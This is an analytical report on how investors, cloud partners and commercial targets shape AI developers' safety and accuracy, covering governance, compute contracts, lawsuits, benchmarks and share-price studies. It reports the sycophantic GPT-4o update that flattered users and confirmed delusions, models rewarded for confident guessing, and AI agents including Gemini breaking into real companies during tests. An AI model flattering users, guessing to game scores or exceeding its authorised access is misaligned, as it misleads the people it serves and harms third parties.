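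The board's design made this easy because Microsoft and OpenAI both wanted the product on the market and OpenAI depended on Microsoft for its computers, so nobody involved had much to gain from enforcing the rule. OpenAI's own managers could also be careless about reviews. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in the Musk case that Sam Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Zico Kolter's committee, which can now halt OpenAI's releases, belongs to the nonprofit and has no seat for a company that sells the models.

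### DeepMind inside Google

Google owns DeepMind and can make decisions for it, whereas Microsoft had to negotiate with OpenAI over most things. DeepMind's founders therefore tried to get promises from Google before they sold the company in 2014. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said afterwards that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board and to keep DeepMind's technology out of military and intelligence work. Google never published the names of the board's members.

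The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's founders had sought a separate legal structure, similar to a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control the most powerful AI. Google, which had covered DeepMind's losses for years, didn't agree, and the talks ended in April 2021. In April 2023, ten weeks after Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI laboratory.

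The promise about military work weakened too. TIME reported in 2024 that about 200 DeepMind employees had signed a letter asking Google to end its military contracts. In February 2025 Google dropped its 2018 pledge not to use AI for weapons. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which argued that democracies should lead in AI, so DeepMind's leaders may have changed their minds rather than simply been overruled by Google.

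DeepMind's founders had only an informal understanding with Google, which sets the lab's budget. They had no voting power like that of OpenAI's Foundation or Anthropic's founders, so DeepMind has the least formal protection of the three leading developers against its main funder.

Being part of Google has an advantage for safety because Google makes most of its money from advertising, so it can hold back a model for a year and still pay for its chips. It did something similar with a chatbot before ChatGPT came out, and the two engineers who built it left the company.

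### Google and Character.AI

The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that Google's executives had refused to release a chatbot built by two Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, because it fell short of the company's standards for safety and fairness. The pair left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, whose users talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities or friends. It became popular with teenagers. Google's caution kept it from offering this kind of product for a while, but the public could still get one from Character.AI, and Google's cloud business later supplied the start-up with computing power.

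In August 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and hired back the startup's founders, Shazeer and De Freitas, along with some of their colleagues. Character.AI kept the app and its millions of users.

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide that February after months of conversations with one of the company's chatbots. Google argued that it and Character.AI were separate companies and that it had played no part in designing or running the app. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of Garcia's claims go ahead, including claims against Google over its contribution to the technology. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations that November. In January 2026 both companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families who had sued, so no jury decided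 how much responsibility Google bore.

Futurism reported that Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. In early December the company said a buyer had won its platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. That is just over 1% of what Google reportedly paid for the licence and the staff. Users' data will go to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of under-18s.

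The case is a small example of the problem of judgment-proof companies, which can't pay the damages they owe. A family that won a large award against Character.AI now would have to share the company's remaining assets with its other creditors, while Google could pay any likely award in full. If courts regularly held backers liable for technology they had licensed or helped to build, victims could collect from the richest company involved, and backers would have more reason to check who was using a product before funding it. The ruling in Florida was a step in that direction. But a large company could also respond by hiring the people it wanted and leaving the product and its risks with a company that couldn't pay damages.

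### Anthropic's computing bill

Anthropic's cloud partners have no vote, and Amazon has no board seat, even as an observer. Their main influence probably comes from how much Anthropic owes them. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic reported $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Some of these commitments had grown a lot in a few weeks. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* gives figures from a draft prospectus that Reuters saw in September, and Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) gives figures from the 2 November version.

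| Supplier | September draft (CNA) | November version (Infobae) | If Anthropic needs less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $111.1 billion | $121.3 billion, until July 2033 | It pays the difference |
| Amazon | $110 billion | $110 billion, until April 2036 | It pays the difference |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | At least $44.9 billion | It still pays, unless Microsoft breaks the contract |
| SpaceX | Up to $84.5 billion | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | It can leave on 90 days' notice from March |

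Anthropic told investors that the incentives of Amazon, Google and Microsoft "may not be fully aligned" with its own. It also warned that a supplier could cut off its computing power or charge more for it.

SpaceX is the most unusual of the four because it owns xAI, which makes the rival chatbot Grok. Anthropic agreed in May to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By October the companies had expanded the deal to about $3.1 billion a month, starting in December, Hindustan Times reports. The new amount is more than half of what Anthropic earned in an average month of the third quarter.

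SpaceX therefore profits when Anthropic needs more chips and loses when Claude takes customers from Grok. Under the May terms, either side could end the deal on 90 days' notice. If SpaceX still has that right, it could leave Anthropic three months to replace the capacity, probably at the high prices Anthropic paid for short-term computing in the third quarter. SpaceX would give up about $37 billion a year by ending the deal.

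### What a fixed bill does to a decision to withhold a model

A fixed bill for computing makes it more expensive to withhold a model. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about $2.4 billion on serving customers, or about 15 cents for each dollar of sales, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. At that rate, a new model that would bring in $5 billion would cost about $750 million to serve. If Anthropic paid for computing only as it used it, withholding the model would leave it $4.25 billion worse off. If it had to pay for the chips anyway, it would lose the full $5 billion, or about 18% more.

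While chips are scarce, long contracts for them add little to the cost of withholding a model, because the developer can put the chips to other uses. Anthropic currently has more demand than it can serve and treats all its computing power as a single pool, so it could use the chips to sell older models or train new ones. More than 70% of its computing bill already went to work other than serving customers.

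This could change as the new capacity arrives. Infobae reports that Anthropic must pay $69.8 billion in the year to September 2027 and a total of $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. After the first year, the payments average roughly $116 billion a year, about 70% more than Anthropic's sales at their third-quarter rate. If sales grew quickly enough, the company could pay the bill and still take its time over a release. If they stalled, it might have idle chips, dwindling cash and a finished model that could bring in revenue. In those conditions, a safety team would find it hardest to argue successfully for a delay.

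Anthropic has some room to reduce its computing commitments. About $213.8 billion of them, nearly a quarter of the total, is subject to termination rights or to conditions involving financing, buildings and regulatory approval. The SpaceX contract also allows Anthropic to exit. But a company that cancelled computing contracts to afford a delay would also have less computing power for its next model.

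One of Anthropic's contracts penalises weak sales more directly. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, drawing on Fortune, reports that Anthropic may give the chip maker Broadcom up to $42 billion in convertible notes to cover its lease payments. The notes normally carry 9% interest, but if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom may be able to convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price.

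On the full $42 billion, the higher rate would cost an extra $1.7 billion a year. The discount would let Broadcom convert its notes into about $49.4 billion of stock, a gain of $7.4 billion at other shareholders' expense. The funding conditions reward fast selling, with no reported exception for sales that a developer gave up for safety.

Anthropic can avoid the penalty by paying its leases in cash. At the end of September, before the listing, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. It told investors the listing could give it more freedom to choose its equipment and sources of funding. Selling shares to the public may therefore have reduced its dependence on suppliers, though it added shareholders who want growth.

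The only real test yet of how much Anthropic's cloud contracts limit its choices came before most of the bills were due. In June 2026 the company suspended access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, and restored it in early July after reworking their safeguards, according to Hindustan Times. It still made an operating profit in the quarter when the suspension began. Anthropic also said it was working more closely with the US government on tests before release, so officials may have partly influenced the decision. An equally long suspension in 2028, with a bill of over $100 billion a year, would be a much stronger test.

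### Safeguards that partners have added

Cloud partners have sometimes made releases safer. By 2023 Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI's models included a filter that scans users' requests and the models' answers for harmful content. Microsoft also switched its filters on by default for Llama 2, a Meta model that other companies could download and run without those filters. For Bing, it admitted users gradually, linked answers to their sources, and tested the chatbot both with people trying to break it and with people using it normally. Those tests didn't prevent the trouble with Sydney, but a developer working alone might have tested less.

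Partners can also influence developers through how they sell models. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that Microsoft planned to add a safety category to the rankings of models it sells to cloud customers. Businesses could then compare models on, for example, whether they produce hateful text or could help someone make a dangerous weapon. Customers could still buy the lowest-ranked model, but the ranking would give developers a reason to care about safety results that most buyers would otherwise never see.

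Microsoft was preparing to sell Grok 4 in July 2025 when an earlier version of Grok praised Hitler in public posts. The Verge reported that Microsoft then put Grok 4 through more safety testing and at first offered it only to selected customers. Microsoft didn't put the model on general sale until late September.

The delay of Grok 4 cost Microsoft little, because customers who couldn't get it could buy an OpenAI model from the same service. A partner that sells many models loses little by holding one back, while the developer may lose most of its income, so partners could in principle be stricter than developers. But with Bing, Microsoft had its own product to launch and a rival to beat, and it moved faster than OpenAI had advised.

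Microsoft's reasons for caution also don't cover every risk. Business customers don't want a chatbot that praises Hitler, so filtering out hateful text protects Microsoft's sales as well as the public. But those filters would probably have done little to stop OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face.

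## Whether commercial targets make chatbots more or less accurate

A filter like Microsoft's catches hateful text but does little about polite, wrong answers. How often a chatbot gives such answers depends mostly on how its developer trains it and which scores the developer uses to choose between versions. Commercial targets can affect both. A company that wants more users may train its model to please people, and sometimes the pleasing answer is false. A company that sells to banks and law firms has more reason to train its model to get facts right, or to indicate when it can't.

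### From user counts to training signals

Many people use ChatGPT for free, so OpenAI's valuation depends partly on how many free users it has and what they might pay for later. In late 2025 the company was valued at $500 billion and ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, or $625 per user. At that rate, 5% more users would have added $25 billion. Investors don't price a company exactly this way, but the calculation helps explain why managers watch the number of users.

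For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to count how many people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, told them this was controversial because some colleagues didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025 the share of people who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

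Usage figures can influence a model's answers through A/B tests, in which a developer gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. OpenAI looks at how often these users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which of two answers they prefer, and how much they use the product. A version that does well on these measures is more likely to be released to everyone.

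Users' reactions can also enter training directly. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI combines signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot if their business plan is sound, and only 20 of the plans are. A candid model would disappoint 80 people and, if half of them pressed thumbs-down, get 40 bad ratings. A model that praised every plan would be wrong 80 times but might get no bad ratings. Training on those ratings alone would teach the model to flatter users.

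### The flattering update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it markedly sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It published a fuller account on 2 May.

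That account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked helpful alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many candidates and A/B tested the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. Users preferred the answers of this version, which employees called HH, and four employees said users were also more likely to come back to it daily.

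Staff who tried HH were less keen. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it seemed off, but the two accounts differ on how clear its warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Managers released HH despite their experts' doubts because the trial users had liked it. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call".

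In April 2025, OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although OpenAI had instructed the model to avoid it in its published guidelines and Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI did test for hallucination (confident false statements) and deception, but mainly to track progress, not to block a launch. A less accurate model could therefore have passed its review if users liked it.

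Outside the trial, many users complained at once. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential". OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began withdrawing the update on Monday, three days after finishing the release.

The quick reversal gives some support to the commercial case for safety, since flattery that users can see is bad for business. But public ridicule prompted the correction, after the company's own measurements had favoured the flattering version. A short trial won't detect the problem if a person enjoys a week of compliments and only later notices that the advice was poor. OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

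The rollback didn't remove all of the flattery. OpenAI went back to a version from March, which employees called GG, and said it had "more balanced behavior". But Sam Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions. OpenAI gave priority to accuracy in these subjects, but a model can improve at them while becoming less accurate about whether a user's idea is any good.

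Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions an investor or a cloud partner. Their explanation involves users' preferences, incomplete tests and a bad decision by managers.

### Return visits as a target

In the spring and summer of 2025, ChatGPT told an accountant in New York that he lived in a simulated reality, and told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases are partly failures of accuracy, because the chatbot kept confirming false beliefs.

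Reporters can find such cases but can't say how common they are, or how many of the people would have become ill anyway. After replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI found in its own analysis that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is 560,000 of its 800 million users, but the figure doesn't show that ChatGPT caused their symptoms.

Researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more, so heavy use could be a symptom of these problems rather than their cause. Either way, a company that counts every extra visit as a success would be counting many visits from people who were doing badly.

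GPT-5 pushed back more against delusions, and Stanford psychiatrists who tested it with the nonprofit Common Sense Media judged it better at detecting mental health problems. Some users found it cold. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange" to all staff, writing that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

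The memo is the clearest reported link between a usage target and a complaint about how a model behaves. Four employees described the message to the Times and said Turley blamed rivals. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI was under "enormous pressure to justify its sky-high valuation", but they quote no investor who asked for more users or a friendlier chatbot. Their inference is reasonable, though competition with Google for the same users could also explain the target.

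OpenAI argues that people return to a product because it is useful, and describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Return visits do partly measure usefulness, since few people keep consulting an adviser who is obviously wrong. They are a poor measure when users can't check the answers or would rather not hear the truth.

### What the lawsuits add

Florida made similar accusations in a June 2026 complaint, which Fox Business summarises in *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. The state alleges that OpenAI brought forward GPT-4o's original launch in May 2024 to beat a Google release by one day. It also alleges that testing that should have taken months took a week, and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted longer.

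Florida also quotes an email to OpenAI's board in which Jan Leike, who led a team working on the control of very advanced AI, wrote that the company was "prioritizing the product and revenue above all else", with safety third. This is stronger evidence than the state's own description of OpenAI's motives, because an insider wrote it at the time. The state alleges that OpenAI exploited users to raise its "market value", which would connect the harm to investors. But the passages Fox Business reports show OpenAI competing with Google and pursuing sales, not an investor telling it to do so.

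*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the suits that eight more states filed against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Many of the claims resemble those that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, settled in August over teenagers' use of social media. The eight states share lawyers, and large passages of their complaints are identical, so the suits shouldn't count as eight independent investigations. The claims are still allegations, but if the cases proceed, the states may obtain internal documents about usage targets, which outsiders now know about only from anonymous employees.

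### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, to free users and subscribers on its cheapest plan. Anthropic mocked the idea in a Super Bowl commercial. Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI researcher, resigned in February over the advertisements. According to The New Republic, she argued that the company risked copying social media companies, which design products to hold people's attention.

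Advertising can make long conversations profitable for OpenAI. A subscriber who pays a flat monthly fee costs the company more with every question, so it gains nothing directly from keeping that person talking. If the same person sees advertisements, each extra question can bring in money, and the company profits when that money exceeds the cost of answering. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a search costs Google almost nothing, while a chatbot's reply is more expensive. As computing gets cheaper, more questions will be profitable.

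A correct answer that resolves a question in one reply would then earn less than a vague one that leads to three more questions. Advertisers could also dislike some true answers, for example when a user asks whether an expensive mattress is better than a cheap one. There is no public evidence yet that advertisements have altered what ChatGPT tells people, but these are reasons to watch for a change. A useful check would compare the accuracy of its answers to the same questions for users who see advertisements and subscribers who don't.

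### Why guessing pays

Chatbots also make mistakes that have little to do with flattery. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a paper by Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, traces some of these to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word of a text, with no commercial target involved. A model can learn the patterns of grammar, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the theory predicts that after this stage the model will give false answers to at least 20% of questions about birthdays.

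Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in such cases, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average if it guesses and zero if it says it doesn't know. Developers use these scores to choose between versions of a model, so they may choose one that guesses over one that says when it doesn't know.

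The paper's remedy is to make errors costly. Suppose a test's designers want a model to answer only when its chance of being right is above some threshold *t*. They can give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong one. A model whose chance of being right is *p* then scores on average:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

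The expected score for answering is positive only when *p*, the model's confidence that its answer is right, is greater than the threshold *t*. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 60% sure gains 0.6 points on average from being right and loses 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 from being wrong, for a total of −0.6, so it does better not to answer.

| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score when 60% sure | Average score when 80% sure |
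|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

(The 2025 paper prints the cost at 75% as 2, which is a slip. The version that appeared in *Nature* in 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, has 3.)

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some credit, but its marking scheme could still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer with invented details.

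The researchers also tested a way to reduce errors in four leading models, using 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered twice, compared its two answers, and declined to answer if they disagreed. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, which would lower its score on leaderboards that rank models by accuracy. When the researchers deducted a point for each wrong answer, its average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28, which implies that wrong answers fell from about 44% of questions to 14%. The other three models showed the same pattern. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in each question, the method improved scores under every rule, including the one with no penalty.

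This explanation suits OpenAI, because it places much of the blame on tests that the whole industry uses. Public tests don't prevent a developer from penalising wrong answers in its own training, and OpenAI's guidelines already rank a wrong answer as worse than no answer. The explanation is most convincing when applied to marketing, because a company that trains its model to be careful looks worse to customers and investors who compare headline scores.

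### Whether the tests have changed

By late 2026 the tests had changed only in part. *Designing for Doubt* (June 2026) found that under most scoring rules for AI agents, guessing still scores at least as well as stopping to ask. In one test, an agent updates a database and the marking software checks only the final contents, so an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number scores as well as one that looked it up. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (September 2026) made the same criticism of four well-known tests, though all four date from 2021 or earlier.

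Newer rankings penalise errors to some extent. The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes an index that combines nine tests, described in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. One of them, AA-Omniscience, has 3,000 factual questions. A model's accuracy on this test makes up 10% of the index, and another 5% depends on its hallucination rate. That rate is the share of the questions the model failed to get right on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining or answering only in part.

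Even this small weight can matter. A model that knows 60 answers out of 100 and admits that it doesn't know the rest would earn 6 index points for accuracy and the full 5 for avoiding hallucination, or 11 in total. If it guessed on the other 40 and got eight right, it would earn 6.8 for accuracy and none for avoiding hallucination, which is 4.2 points lower.

However, the index now rewards less certain guesses. According to VentureBeat, an earlier version weighted accuracy and hallucination at 6.25% each. Under those weights, the same model would have needed to be at least 71% sure to gain by answering one more question, compared with 56% under the current weights. Most of the other eight tests still give zero for both a failed attempt and an honest refusal.

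### How the developers compare

AA-Omniscience also has a net score, the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists the leading models in the October 2026 version of the test. The published figures are enough to estimate how often each model was wrong and how it would have scored if each wrong answer deducted 3 points.

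| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score | If a wrong answer cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google, earlier test) | 54% | 41% | 5% | 13 | −69 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic, earlier test) | 43% | 33% | 24% | 10 | −56 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 59% | 5% | 36% | 54 | 44 |

Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most correct answers. Gemini 4 Carbon gave fewer correct answers but was wrong much less often, because it usually declined to answer when it lacked the information. A buyer who can check every answer might prefer Claude, while one who can't should prefer Gemini.

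Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, almost never declined questions it couldn't answer correctly. Its successor gave only slightly more right answers but about an eighth as many wrong ones. The comparison isn't exact, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, but that change lowered most models' scores, so it can't explain the gain. Google's reliance on advertising evidently didn't stop it from making the model that was best at declining questions it would get wrong.

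Selling mostly to companies did not give Anthropic a clear lead either. On the previous version of the test, Artificial Analysis gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 43, although OpenAI built its business on a consumer chatbot. If the type of customer determined accuracy, the scores should probably have been further apart. However, they measure only factual recall, and customers who buy an AI agent may care more about whether it reports its own work truthfully.

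The hallucination rate alone is a poor guide to accuracy. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on the previous version, 1%, but it is a very small model that presumably answered few questions.

### What business customers ask for

Businesses supply most of Anthropic's revenue, and some have helped build tests that reflect what they want from AI. Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, worked with Artificial Analysis on a test of 120 legal tasks. A document scores zero if it contains one material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. Zapier, whose software connects business applications, built a test of office tasks. In the version Artificial Analysis runs, an agent scores zero on a task if it does something it was supposed to avoid, however much of the work it completed.

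These rules are far stricter about errors than the older academic tests, and they come from companies that build products on other firms' models. They are good evidence of what such customers want, but there is less evidence of what they buy, and neither test's published description mentions a company that changed suppliers because of a score. Customers who chose Claude because it writes better code were choosing a kind of accuracy, since code has to be correct to work, but that is little evidence of whether they would pay for a model that admits ignorance more often.

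Anthropic also has a reason to please individuals, since they could bring in business customers. Its prospectus calls them a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", because people who like Claude at home recommend it at work. The distinction between consumer and business companies is therefore less firm than the revenue figures suggest. The New Republic points out that Anthropic states in the same document that the effects of regular use on mental health and social behaviour "are not yet fully understood".

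A few business customers are large enough to make demands. Two of them supply about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, and The New Republic reports that they are widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft. If so, Microsoft, which has invested in Anthropic, is also one of its biggest customers. If Microsoft asked for fewer errors, an outsider would have trouble telling whether it was acting as a customer or as an investor.

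No document made public so far shows a backer asking a developer for more accurate answers or for a chatbot that keeps people talking. The closest evidence of pressure for growth is Mira Murati's testimony about a revenue target linked to Microsoft's investment, but OpenAI could decide how to meet that target. On accuracy, the closest example is a warning that OpenAI, the developer, reportedly gave Microsoft, its backer, before Bing's chatbot launched.

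## What investors reward: share prices, votes and due diligence

Investors as a group leave a more regular public record than private messages between backers and developers, which usually come out only through lawsuits or leaks. Share prices move when companies report accidents, shareholders vote on AI proposals at annual meetings, and some venture firms publish what they check before investing. These records cover far more investors than Microsoft's emails do, but none of them directly measures how much investors want accurate or safe AI.

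### Separating an accident from the day's other news

A share price can fall for many reasons, so a fall on the day of an accident proves little. Economists use a method called an event study to estimate how much of the fall the accident caused. *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen, 2026) explains the method for lawyers. The analyst uses past data to estimate how the stock normally moves with its industry and the wider market, then predicts its return on the day of the news. The abnormal return is the difference between the actual and predicted returns.

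Suppose a developer's stock normally moves 1.2% for every 1% move in an index of AI companies. On the day the developer reports an accident, the index falls 2% and the stock falls 5%. An analyst would have expected the stock to fall 2.4%, so the abnormal return is −2.6%, or $26 billion for a company worth $1 trillion. If the stock's abnormal return has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points on ordinary days, it would move at least 2.6 points up or down on about one day in twelve without any accident, so most economists would not call the result statistically significant.

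The method is harder to use for AI because news about one company often changes the value of others. In February 2026 Anthropic released a tool for legal work, and shares in the publishers Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer fell. In the example, the accident might have made investors expect stricter rules for every AI company. If that caused the whole 2% fall in the index, the accident lowered the developer's share price by 5%, and the event study left out almost half of that fall.

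The error can also make a loss look too big. When Intel announced a delay to its next generation of chips in 2020, its rival AMD's shares rose, so comparing Intel with an industry index that included AMD would have overstated Intel's loss. Johannesson and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation without the affected rivals, or looking at prices minute by minute.

### Bard's mistake and Gemini's break-ins

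The best-known case of investors apparently punishing an AI error happened on 8 February 2023. Google had just announced Bard, its answer to ChatGPT, with an advertisement in which the chatbot wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system. Coulter and Bensinger reported in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad* that shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by as much as 9%, cutting its market value by $100 billion. Trading was almost three times as heavy as usual.

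In the headline *A robot's $100 billion error*, Bove (2023) blamed the fall on the mistake, but Google had also disappointed investors with a presentation that day. Coulter and Bensinger reported that both added to worries that Google was losing ground to Microsoft. Losing the search market could cost Google $100 billion in sales, which a wrong answer about a telescope could hardly do. Investors who sold because they feared that loss were punishing Google for falling behind, and its managers could as easily have decided to hurry as to check their facts. The fall also erased only part of Alphabet's 15% gain since the start of the year, and at that day's low the shares were still up about 5%.

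The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 were a more serious failure, but share prices can't show how investors reacted to most of them. OpenAI and Anthropic, which disclosed theirs first, were both private at the time. Meta confirmed a similar incident in August (Fortune, 2026), and Google followed in September.

Google's case began in May, when the security company Irregular was testing Gemini's hacking skills. Irregular had told the model to break into a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real one, and had accidentally left the model connected to the internet. Gemini broke into three real companies, one by guessing passwords and two by using login details it found online. Google said the model stopped each time it realised the target was real. Irregular told Google at the end of July, but Google said nothing publicly until The Wall Street Journal asked, according to Asianet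 Newsable's *GOOGL's Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report*.

Alphabet's shares were up 0.25% in after-hours trading that Friday. In *Google's Gemini AI Hack Leaves GOOG Shares Unmoved*, Holloway (2026) saw no reaction to the hack. The German report *Alphabet-Aktie steigt* described the shares as rising, even though Ireland's data protection regulator had also fined Google more than €400 million over users' location data.

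Nobody has published an event study that would settle whether investors cared about the disclosure. They may have accepted Google's view that no harm was done. They may also have expected the news, since three other developers had already admitted to similar incidents. For example, if the incident would cost Alphabet $10 billion and investors had already put its likelihood at 80%, confirmation would lower the company's value by only $2 billion, which is too little to see in its share price. Either way, disclosing the break-ins seems to have cost shareholders almost nothing, so Google's share price gave it little reason to hide them.

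### Studies of many companies

Averaging over many events gives more reliable results, although the average can still mislead. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports an average abnormal loss of 21% after AI incidents, but it covers only five American firms. If four of them had lost 5% and the fifth had lost 85% for unrelated reasons, the average would be the same. The study estimated that the rest of the financial industry lost 0.13% over three days.

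Large samples can also mislead, as research on hacking shows. Earlier studies generally found that companies lost value after cyber incidents. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* looked at incidents from 2012 to 2022 and corrected for the larger price swings around such events. It also corrected for the tendency of different companies' stocks to move together, which means that 100 incidents provide less information than 100 independent events would. After these corrections, the study found no statistically significant loss across the market. Claims that investors reliably punish companies for AI incidents need to hold up after the same corrections.

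*The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Wang, 2026) is the most careful study of how investors price AI's social risks. Ceccarelli and Wang studied share prices around the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 because it suddenly made investors think about what AI could do and what could go wrong. They sorted US companies into five groups by their ESG scores (ratings of environmental, social and governance performance) from before the release. From the day before the release to ten trading days after, the lowest-rated group had an average abnormal return of −2.9% and the highest-rated group about +1.0%.

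Ceccarelli and Wang controlled for how much each company stood to use AI, in case the gap only meant that well-run companies were better placed to profit from it. They found that the link between ESG scores and returns was much stronger among companies with high exposure to AI, and was concentrated in the social part of the scores, particularly privacy and data security. Options that pay out if a stock crashes became relatively more expensive for low-rated companies, while analysts' profit forecasts changed similarly for high- and low-rated companies. Investors seem to have demanded a higher return for holding low-rated stocks because they feared a rare disaster.

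That is a cost to careless companies, but not necessarily to their shareholders. Ceccarelli and Wang also calculated the return from buying low-rated companies with high AI exposure and betting against high-rated ones. The strategy returned about 55% from January 2023 to December 2024. They interpret the profit as payment for bearing the risk. An investor in a careless company can therefore be content if they bought the shares at a low enough price.

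Ceccarelli and Wang checked their result on a second event, the firing of Sam Altman in November 2023, and low-rated companies lagged again. They treat the firing as news about AI safety, as some press reports did. OpenAI's board said it fired Altman for a lack of candour, so investors may have been reacting to something else. A more important limit is that the study excludes technology companies, so it measures the risks of using AI, not of developing it. It shows that investors can price the risk that a bank's AI leaks customers' data. The bank would bear part of that loss, whereas an AI developer would not bear most of the harm from a catastrophic release.

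Stock prices also respond to AI's progress. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) compared stocks that usually rise with the AI industry to stocks that don't, using major model releases as news events. Its results support using that tendency to identify the companies with the most at stake in AI's progress. A developer whose investors follow releases this closely can expect its share price to respond to a launch but not to a safety test that nobody hears about.

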